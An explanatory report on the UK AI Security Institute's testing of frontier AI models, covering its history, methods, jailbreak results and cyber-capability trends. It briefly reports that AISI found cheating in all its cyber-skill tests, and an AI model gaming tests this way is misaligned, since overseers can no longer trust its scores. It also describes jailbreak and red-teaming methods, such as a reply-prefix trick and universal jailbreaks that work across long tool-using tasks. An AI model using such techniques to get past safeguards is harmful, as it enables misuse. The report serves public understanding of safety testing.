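# What the UK AI Security Institute found in its tests of advanced AI, and how the findings were used

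## What the institute is and how it tests models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models to find out what harm they could do or help people do. It concentrates on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest in OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series. AISI examines these models, often before their release, and reports its findings to the government and the developers. Since May 2024 it has also published some of its results.

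### Founding, name and place in government

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that Rishi Sunak's government set up in the summer of 2023. In June of that year, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had only one AI researcher, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled in AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). Sunak announced a permanent institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, to a House of Lords committee. The government launched the institute on 2 November, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with a press release titled *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

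DSIT made the case for government testing of commercial AI in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It argued that the companies that made the best models ran most of the tests on them, without a common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require secret knowledge that only governments hold. DSIT gave the new institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

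On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said its work "won't change", but the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* narrowed its remit. The institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its earlier work had covered bias, and *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) includes a test in which a model gave career advice to imaginary teenagers. The model suggested diplomacy 93% of the time to one with affluent parents and 13% of the time to one with less well-off parents.

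On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it was breaking up DSIT and moving AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Older documents therefore place AISI in DSIT. AISI's own website still did so in October 2026, though its official government page lists the new department. By then the institute had more than 100 technical staff.

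### Voluntary access and no certificates

AISI can test unreleased models because their developers allow it. At Bletchley, the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to cooperate with governments on safety tests, and by early 2024 AISI was testing a model before its release. Written agreements with several developers came later; *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere among the partners. No law requires this cooperation, so AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only legislation could change that. The lack of legal power matters most for unreleased models, since AISI can query a released model much as any customer would.

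In November 2024, the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the government planned to give AISI a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. In 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers over model access, and of any power to halt a release, among ten gaps in British AI policy in *Guardrails for growth*. By then, a White House request had interrupted AISI's access to new American models for 17 days. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in October 2026 that tests of the latest models were under way, but told reporters that a country reliant on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest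 AI models, minister says*.

AISI is not a regulator, and it takes no responsibility for a developer's decision to release a model. It has said repeatedly since its founding that it does not certify anything, and it wrote in its first technical post that its work "does not provide any assurance that a model is 'safe' or 'unsafe'". It gives no such assurance because a tester who fails to get a dangerous answer out of a model has shown only that those particular attempts failed, and the public may use the model in ways that no tester thought of. A company that advertised such a result as AISI's approval of its model would be misusing it.

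The institute does not test every model. In 2024 it lacked the staff to do so, so it chose the new models it thought most likely to have harmful abilities, based on factors such as the computing power used to train them and how widely people would be able to use them. Its scope includes *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download and run. It had tested 16 models by November 2024 and more than 30 by December 2025.

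### The kinds of test

The cheapest test is a *question set*. AISI puts hundreds of questions to a model, and software scores the replies. For the 2024 tests, experts wrote more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology, including some on automating laboratory work with robots. The model had to answer in its own words instead of picking from a list. People with doctorates or relevant work experience answered questions from the same sets, with web search and up to an hour per question. Their score is the *expert baseline* that models are compared with. This baseline is rather limited, because only two experts answered each basic biology question and three answered each advanced chemistry question.

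Marking free text by hand is slow, so AISI had another language model do it and compared its marks with those of human experts. The automated marker accepted as correct less than 1% of the replies that the humans judged wrong. It was less reliable on partly correct answers. Agreement between the marker and the humans, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the humans themselves. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. AISI reported that it had since improved the marker.

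In a *capture-the-flag task*, the author hides a string of text, the flag, where the model can reach it only by solving a security problem, for instance by sending a server the right queries. The flag is the same every time, so a program can check the answer. A model's training data may include published exercises and their solutions, so in 2024 AISI added ten private tasks of its own to 95 public ones written for school and university students. It gave each model three attempts at each task and counted the task as passed if any attempt succeeded. A 50% pass rate therefore means that the model solved half the tasks at least once, and its success rate per attempt may be lower.

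For tasks like these, AISI connects the model to a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. In 2024 the tools were a command line, a file editor and a way to run Python programs. The model issues a command, receives the output and decides what to do next. AISI uses the same set-up for *agent tasks* outside security, such as repairing a fault on a Linux computer.

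AISI rates the difficulty of an agent task by estimating how long a human expert would need to complete it. In the 2024 tests, short tasks would take an expert less than an hour, and long ones more than four hours, in some cases up to 20. Models could use up to 300,000 tokens, the fragments of words they read and write, on a short task and 10 million on a long one. A model that ran out of tokens before finishing failed the task. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. The *doubling time* is how long it takes for that length to double.

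A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt a whole attack, whereas a capture-the-flag task usually isolates one problem. In early 2026, for example, AISI tested seven models on two ranges it had built and measured how far each got through a long sequence of attack steps. Ranges are closer to real intrusions, but they are still simulations, and how much a success means depends partly on what the range includes or leaves out.

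*Long written tasks* are a similar test for science. The model must produce an extended piece of work, such as a complete laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. A person or model that can answer isolated questions about a procedure may still write instructions that fail in the laboratory.

All of these tests measure ability. Another group concerns *safeguards*, the training and filters with which a developer tries to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. An input that gets past them is a *jailbreak*. In *red-teaming*, experts try to break the safeguards on purpose; one old and simple trick is to tell the model to begin its reply with words like "Sure, I'm happy to help". AISI's procedure in 2024 had several steps:

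1. Testers put harmful questions to the model without any trick and recorded the *compliance rate*, the share that it answered instead of refusing.
2. They developed an attack on a small set of questions, then tried it on questions they had kept back, to make sure that it worked more generally.
3. They measured compliance again, once for the first reply and once for the most compliant of five.
4. They ran the same attack on harmless questions about similar subjects, to see whether the model still answered correctly. A jailbreak that leaves a model talking nonsense is less of a threat.

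In later work, AISI has also measured how long its experts take to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a range of harmful requests.

*Uplift studies* measure how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. AISI recruits people who resemble possible users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, and tests whether access to a model makes them better at a potentially harmful task than existing tools such as internet search would. The studies follow the format of a randomised controlled trial, in which participants are given the model at random so that the two groups do not differ systematically in other ways. They are slower than quiz-style tests and need many volunteers, but they give better evidence of whether a model would help a real person, which is closer to what a minister would want to know.

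AISI also runs *randomised trials on people* to measure how a model affects its users' opinions or feelings, rather than whether it can complete a task. In 2025 it used them to study AI companionship among British participants. Its persuasion experiments, published in *Science* that year, had more than 76,000 participants.

AISI runs many of its model tests on Inspect, its own software, which it made freely available in spring 2024. Outsiders can therefore examine the software even when the test questions are secret. Other governments and some leading AI developers have since adopted it.

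### How results reach the public

In its early days, AISI kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. It said it would publish only some results, leaving out anything commercially or militarily sensitive. Its first technical results, published on 20 May 2024, covered five leading models already in public use, which AISI identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model.

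Late in 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint reports on two named models, but these were exceptions. In December 2025, AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies. It said it was now publishing more because AI was progressing quickly and the public needed data to make sense of what was coming. The Trends Report combined selected results from two years of tests, and in 2026 separate reports on named models became common. AISI still chooses what to release, so the public record is a selection from its tests.

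The table lists the main publications in date order. Some posts in AISI's list have no date, so for these the table gives a month or season based on the neighbouring entries.

| Date | Publication |
|---|---|
| 9 February 2024 | *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, on methods and early studies |
| 20 May 2024 | First technical results, on five unnamed models |
| 19 November 2024 | Joint UK–US report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
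| 18 December 2024 | Joint UK–US report on OpenAI's o1 |
| Spring 2025 | RepliBench, a set of tests on self-replication |
| 4 December 2025 | Persuasion study in *Science* |
| 18 December 2025 | First Frontier AI Trends Report |
| Spring 2026 | Reports on the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| May 2026 | *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* |
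| July 2026 | Joint UK–US report on the cyber skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model |
| 28 September 2026 | Report on the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations |
| 23 October 2026 | Follow-up to an incident report on AISI's own cyber testing |
| 29 November 2026 | AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the government published a day later |

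## Safeguards: every tested model could be jailbroken

In May 2024, AISI began publishing its attempts to get past developers' safeguards. It has found a way past them in every system whose safeguards it has reported on, though doing so now takes hours instead of minutes for some models and some kinds of request.

### The May 2024 test

In that first round, AISI published safeguards results for only four of its five anonymous models, leaving out Yellow. The public can therefore check its headline finding, that "all tested LLMs" (large language models) were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, for only four models.

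The harmful questions came from two sets. One was HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that researchers use to compare models. Because it is public, developers may have trained their models to refuse its requests. The other set was private and covered the abilities that worried AISI most. Its questions were about information that people rarely need for a harmless purpose. This makes the results easier to interpret, because there is little room to disagree about whether a model should answer, as there would be with a borderline question about household chemicals.

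AISI built a separate attack for each model and described all the attacks as relatively basic. The testers sent ordinary queries through the models' standard interface. An automated marker, backed by human experts, judged whether each reply complied with the request.

Without any attack, compliance was fairly low for most of the models, but it reached 28% for Green on the private harmful questions.

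Under AISI's attacks, all four models complied with almost every question in both the public and private sets at least once in five attempts.

A compliant answer can still be wrong. AISI could not check the harmful answers for accuracy, because neither set of harmful questions had correct answers that it could report. It found no substantial drop in correct answers to its harmless comparison questions after the attack. This is indirect evidence about the harmful answers, since a model might be good at ordinary chemistry but poor at the dangerous parts. AISI therefore claimed only that the models "may" give correct as well as compliant information.

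### Why five attempts beat one

The success rate over five attempts is higher than the rate for a single attempt. Suppose an attack gets a harmful answer on 40% of tries, and each try is independent. The chance that all five tries fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the attacker gets at least one harmful answer about 92% of the time. In general, if the single-attempt rate is *p*, the five-attempt rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. By this formula, an attack that works on 54% of single tries would succeed at least once in five tries about 98% of the time.

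The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so that a refusal on one try does not make a refusal on the next more likely. That is doubtful, because AISI used the same attack on the same question each time. At the opposite extreme, a model might always answer 40% of the questions and always refuse the other 60%, in which case five attempts would succeed no more often than one. Real models probably fall in between, because each reply is partly random but some questions are harder to get answered than others.

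The relevant rate depends on the attacker. The five-attempt rate is more relevant for someone who can retry easily and recognise a good answer. A novice who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one gains less from the extra attempts, and an attacker whose account the developer suspends may not get to make them.

### Two meanings of "universal"

AISI uses "universal jailbreak" to mean one attack that works across many requests to one model. Finding one doesn't show that every model can be broken, since the other models might resist attack. Every model might also have some weakness even if attackers needed a new trick for each question. Neither claim means that one attack breaks every model, and in May 2024 AISI used a different attack for each model.

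In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reserved the term "jailbreak" for attacks that consistently produce accurate information and let a user carry out a harmful process needing many exchanges with the model. Getting a model to say something offensive once does not count. By this standard, a universal jailbreak is much more useful to someone with a long project, because they do not have to start again at every step.

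In December 2025, AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The forbidden information these attacks extracted was close in accuracy to what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. This is a stronger result than the one from May 2024, because several developers had since added filters and extra training meant to stop this kind of attack.

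### From ten minutes to seven hours

The same report contained the most encouraging safeguards result AISI has published. It compared two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the older model's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the newer model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new attack. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well.

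The ratio comes from one pair of models and is sensitive to small changes in the shorter time. If the older model had taken 15 minutes instead of 10, the ratio would have been 28. The two times also measure somewhat different work, since applying a known attack is quicker than inventing one. The older model's weakness had already been published, and the expert might otherwise have needed much longer than 10 minutes to find it. Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

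Still, an increase from minutes to a working day is unlikely to be just a measurement error. AISI attributed the increase to new layers of protection, such as separate programs that monitor conversations as they happen and training that teaches a model to reason about safety rules. It also expected a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

This covers only the effort of finding an attack. Once someone has published a working attack, others need little skill to reuse it until the developer fixes the weakness, as in the 10-minute result.

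News coverage described the improvement more broadly than the test supported. Computer Weekly wrote that the time to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours "across multiple model generations", although the published comparison was between two models. UKTN (2025), a technology news site, reported a roughly 40-fold improvement, along with AISI's finding that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied between companies. AISI had limited its claim of improvement to the best-protected models and to "certain malicious request categories".

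### Why some requests are better protected than others

The limit to certain categories matters because the same model can be hard to break on one subject and easy on another. The table gives the times AISI's red team reported in late 2025. The figures for different developers and kinds of request are Davies's approximations.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
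| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, on different kinds of request | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |

AISI gave two reasons for the gap between subjects. Developers often build filters that block only one kind of misuse, and some subjects are easier to block without annoying legitimate users. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, whereas security staff ask about software weaknesses every day. Protection also varied within a subject, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

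AISI attributed the difference between developers' safeguards mostly to how much effort and money each company had spent on building and testing them, and to which of its products it had chosen to protect. Some very recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks.

AISI found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks. It used data from a public contest that it ran with Gray Swan AI, a security company, in which people tried to break many models. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA score accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies saw a slight upward trend in the data, but nothing close to a 40-fold change. He recalled that when he entered the field, people expected smarter models to see through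 attacks by themselves. A more capable model may even be easier to break if its developer does not improve the defences to match.

Open-weight models are the hardest to protect. Anyone who downloads one can easily remove its refusals and run it without filters, and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded. The published summary of Davies's talk describes them as 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. One possible remedy is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported a test of this approach on open-weight models that work with proteins. The filtering removed the targeted abilities and left others intact, but the effect did not necessarily survive further training, which anyone with a copy of the model can carry out.

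AISI still considers safeguards useful. The cost of building a model with a given ability has tended to fall quickly, so an ability that only a few well-protected models have today will probably appear later in models with weaker protection. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay the point at which misuse becomes cheap and easy. This gives governments and companies time to prepare, for instance by fixing software that such models could be used to attack.

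### Results in 2026

In February 2026, AISI announced *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours are a less complete measure of effort when software does part of the searching, so a fair comparison also has to count computing time and the number of queries.

AISI's other safeguards results that year mostly concerned hacking and appeared in *system cards*, the reports that developers publish with a model on its abilities, tests and risks. One of the clearest is in the card for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI (2026) updated in April. AISI found a universal jailbreak that drew forbidden content from the model for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but AISI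 could not check whether the final set-up worked because the version it received had a configuration error.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported a similar figure in May, saying it took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The article also describes a demonstration in which the red team got another AI system to supply a list of materials and a recipe for a lethal mixture. The New York Times agreed not to name that system.

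Jailbreaking GPT-5.5 took six hours, close to the seven hours the Trends Report gave for biological misuse. The similar times do not show that progress had stopped, because the subject, the model and the attackers' experience all differed. Davies had said that his team devised more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improved, so the time could stay the same while both attacks and defences got better.

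OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to block them. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks, such as finding software weaknesses and developing ways to exploit them, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its abilities on public hacking tests. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific attacks before release, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

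OpenAI showed AISI's testers the exact wording of its rules, the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations, and the filters' decisions as they happened, none of which a criminal would see. This access makes sense for a developer because it helps find weaknesses sooner, but an outsider would probably need more time to find the same attacks. "Within hours" is therefore not an estimate of how long the safeguards would hold against the public.

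An independent comparison later that month was more favourable to the same model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 resisted every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to jailbreak.

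The two results on GPT-5.6 can both be right, because AISI had inside information and tested versions that OpenAI was still fixing, while FAR.AI published its comparison three weeks after the release. FAR.AI's failure to break the model also shows only that the model withstood the attacks FAR.AI tried within its budget. The leaderboard confirms AISI's earlier finding that protection depends heavily on the developer.

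Some harmful requests still needed no jailbreak. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best performers on the same test. It answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly. The 34% of high-risk prompts it did not refuse does not show that safeguards had weakened since 2024, when the figure for the Green model was 28%, because the questions were different.

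OpenAI's own measurements also suggest that protection is uneven. On test sets that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gain is in the model's refusals, which are only one part of the protection.

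### Whether a jailbreak amounts to harm

A forbidden answer from a model may be wrong, available in a library, or useless to someone without training, so getting one does not necessarily lead to harm. AISI acknowledged much of this when it warned, alongside the 40-fold comparison, that compliance may not indicate risk, because compliance does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

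Anthropic made this argument in 2026 after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It added that its strongest protections are separate from the model, so overcoming the model's refusals does not disable them. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the case did not involve AISI. But it is a reminder that people use the word "jailbreak" for anything from an embarrassing reply to a working set of instructions.

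OpenAI makes a more general version of the argument, which is that serious misuse takes many steps. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated advice tailored to each problem, and a major cyber-attack would take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If every exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker would need far more time and effort. Suppose each attempt worked 95% of the time and the task took 50 exchanges. If the attempts were independent, the chance of completing all 50 without a refusal would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The attacker can try again after a refusal, but each refusal causes delay and may draw the developer's attention to the account.

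This is a good argument against worrying much about one-off jailbreaks. It is much weaker for the universal jailbreaks that AISI looks for, because they keep working from one exchange to the next, so an attacker doesn't need a new one each time. The results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 matter because AISI's attacks worked in long tasks with tools, where OpenAI expected repeated refusals to slow an attacker down.

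An attack can also defeat the model's training but fail against the whole system. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips (about 80 years on a single chip) to search automatically for jailbreaks, and tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of security tasks. With blocking switched off, the attack barely reduced the model's ability: it solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards of the time switched on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and after further changes it succeeded on none. That last result applies only to this attack, and AISI's testers found others.

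How much a successful jailbreak helps an attacker also depends on what the model can do. Getting past a weak model's safeguards gains an attacker little, but the same compliance rate is more serious in a model that can plan an intrusion. Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks on a scale of severity instead of asking only whether one exists, and it published an early draft of the scale when it made Fable 5 available again in 2026. AISI's public results do not yet use such a scale. They show that skilled testers can get past the safeguards and roughly how long it takes, but they do not measure the harm that an ordinary attacker could then do.

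## Cyber skills: harder tasks and longer tasks

Hacking is one of the abilities that make a jailbroken model dangerous, and AISI has tracked it since 2023. At first AISI counted the security tasks that models solved, and later it also estimated the length of the tasks they could complete. Both measures rose quickly, and by spring 2026 the newest models were close to the limit of what AISI's single tasks could measure.

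### School and university exercises

For its May 2024 capture-the-flag tests, AISI took 83 tasks from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's contest for school students, and 12 from CSAW, New York University's contest for university students. The other 10 were AISI's own private tasks.

AISI reported that the best of the five anonymous models solved more than half of the school-level tasks. On the university-level tasks, the models sometimes reverse-engineered a file, working out what a program does without its source code, but they made no progress on any other type of problem. Cryptography tasks, which require breaking a weak encryption scheme, were the hardest overall. For the harder tasks, AISI gave the models specialist security software similar to what human contestants use, so a lack of tools probably does not explain the failures.

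The private tasks tested whether models were repeating answers from their training data. A model that had read the answer to a public exercise could repeat the flag without solving the exercise, but AISI had never published the private tasks. The models did about as well on the private tasks as on the public ones, so AISI concluded that leaked answers were unlikely to explain the scores. With 10 private tasks, each worth 10 percentage points, this check could detect only a large effect. It also depends on the private tasks being about as hard as the public ones.

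Even an honest score on these exercises said little about real attacks, because most of the tasks came from contests meant for teaching.

### Four levels of difficulty

By December 2025, when it published its Trends Report, AISI was sorting its tasks into four levels by how much experience a person would need to solve them. The table shows the levels and the number of tasks at each in the set of 70 that AISI used for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison published in July 2026. The full suite had 96 tasks by then.

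| Level | Who could be expected to solve the tasks | Tasks in the set of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone technical, such as a data analyst, with little or no knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1–3 years of security work, or an opportunistic cyber criminal | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years of security work, or a specialist such as a ransomware developer | 19 |
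| Expert | Someone with at least 10 years of experience and deep knowledge of attack and defence | 8 |

In the summary of the Trends Report, AISI describes apprentices as having less than one year of experience, but in the report's glossary and the July 2026 post, it describes them as having one to three years.

In late 2023, the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of their attempts at apprentice-level tasks. AISI reports that the rate was just over 10% in early 2024, passed 20% in the last quarter of 2024 and reached 50% in the third quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. All of these figures come from a *best-so-far line*, which shows the highest score that any tested model had reached by each date. The line can never fall, and most models from a given date score below it.

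The later percentages are not comparable with those of May 2024, when AISI counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. In the Trends Report, it averaged over ten attempts. If a model has an independent one-in-three chance of solving a task on each attempt, it gets credit for the task about 70% of the time under the old rule and scores 33% on average under the new one.

Models improved quickly at the expert level after that first success. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model had a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. For these runs, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the limit it used at the two easier levels, so some of the gain over older expert-level results may come from the higher limit.

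The expert-level results are also the least certain, because there are only eight tasks at that level. AISI calculates its error bars by dividing the standard deviation of a model's success rates across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. If the standard deviation were 40 percentage points, the standard error would be 8 points for the 25 apprentice-level tasks in the table and 14 points for the eight expert-level tasks. A 10-point gap between two models on expert-level tasks could then easily be due to chance.

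AISI's levels describe the experience it thinks a task requires, so a 50% score at apprentice level does not mean that a model has half the ability of a junior security worker. A real apprentice might solve more or fewer than half of the tasks in the same conditions. Each task also tests only one skill, such as finding a flaw in a web application, and leaves out most of the job. A model that captures a flag may not have solved the problem as intended, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber skills.

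Other features of the tests lower the scores. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools in one leading model's scaffold, which raised the model's average score on a set of development tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model needed only about 13% as many tokens as before to reach a 25% success rate. A determined attacker could do similar work, so a score with a plain scaffold probably understates what a model can do.

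### How AISI estimates a time horizon

The time horizon puts tasks of all levels on one scale, the time a human expert would need. Its other advantage over a percentage score is that it has no upper limit, so AISI can keep adding longer tasks. AISI took the method from METR, a non-profit that estimates time horizons for software work. The steps are as follows.

1. AISI gives each task a length in human time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, explains that it had timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
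2. It runs a model on every task several times and records how often the model succeeds.
3. It fits a curve to the results, with task length along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. The curve normally slopes down, because models fail more often on longer tasks.
4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. This is the model's 50% or 80% time horizon.
5. It repeats this for the most capable models of each period, plots their horizons against their release dates and fits an exponential trend. The doubling time comes from the slope of that trend.

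The curve in the third step is logistic. In its usual form, it gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* controls how steeply the chance falls. An imaginary model with a 50% horizon of one hour and *b* equal to 1 would succeed on 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of attempts at four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes. If *b* were 2, the chance of success would fall more steeply around one hour, and the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

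A horizon is therefore hard to interpret without its success level. The Trends Report used 50%, and on that measure the length of task that models could complete rose from less than 10 minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The May 2026 post used 80% and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, a horizon of 16 minutes. The second figure is lower because 80% is a stricter standard, not because models became less capable.

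AISI estimated that Sonnet would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. This estimate applies to tasks that resemble the ones in AISI's suite, run in its own set-up with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

### From eight months to under five

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. The estimate was the same at 50% and 80% success, as would be expected if the curves kept roughly the same shape as they moved towards longer tasks. The Trends Report called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time might have been shorter. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, at 80% success and for models released since late 2024, when developers began to release *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

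The difference between the two figures is larger than it may seem, because the growth compounds. A doubling time of *d* months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/*d*) in a year.

| Estimate | Success level | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | About 8 months | About 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | About 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, as AISI calculated it | 80% | 4.2 months | About 7.2 times |

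Over two years, the November rate would multiply the horizon by 8 and the February rate by about 34.

The success level does not explain the change, since the November figure also held at 80%. The different periods probably explain some of it, because the trend in the Trends Report goes back to early 2023, while the February estimate leaves out the slower years before reasoning models. It is therefore safer to say that progress since late 2024 exceeded the longer average than to say that the pace nearly doubled in the three months between the estimates.

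To test how much the February figure depended on any one model, AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to 5.3- to 7.6-fold growth a year. The METR comparison gives some further support, because METR used different tasks and a somewhat different set of models. But both organisations use the same method, so the comparison cannot reveal a flaw in it.

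Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either the eight-month or the 4.7-month trend predicted. In May, AISI wrote that it could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it warned against treating the fitted curve as a forecast.

Their exact horizons are also very uncertain, because the models failed almost none of the longest tasks. The suite had six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. A fitted curve can show where a model's ability runs out only if the model fails some tasks. A model that succeeds on every long task would produce the same results whether its success rate started to fall at 15 hours or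 at 50.

### The token limit changes the answer

AISI limited its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare new models with old ones. In March 2026, when it published a study with the company Irregular, AISI explained that such limits had made little difference for years. Many older models soon lost track of the task or could not recover from a mistake, and they mostly kept failing when given more tokens. Newer models keep making progress for much longer.

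AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, reported that about 8% of the cyber tasks were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the best models of the time, the estimate rose from roughly two hours to 14.

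The token limit also affects the speed of progress. For models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI did not calculate a new doubling time from this. As a rough illustration, if the horizon doubles 60% more often, a doubling time of 4.7 months becomes 2.9 months. The 4.7-month figure describes progress under a tight token limit, and progress was probably faster for anyone willing to use more tokens.

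A fixed token limit affects longer tasks most. AISI compared 78 of its cyber tasks with 211 of METR's software tasks and found that the longer a task takes a human, the more tokens models need to solve it. The fewest tokens any model had used to solve a task rose with human time by a power law, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. AISI estimated that models typically need thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour of work and billions for a week. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, but on average, a model that fails a long task is more likely to have run out of tokens than one that fails a short task.

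The 14-hour figure is uncertain partly because it exceeds the longest task in the May suite, which was 12 hours. AISI wrote in May that without the 2.5-million limit, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. For the July estimates it used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme curves and so produces a finite answer even when a model hardly ever fails. With so few failures, the answer depends partly on the strength of the penalty. The results are good evidence that a larger budget greatly lengthens the horizon, but weak evidence that the horizon is 14 hours rather than 10 or 30.

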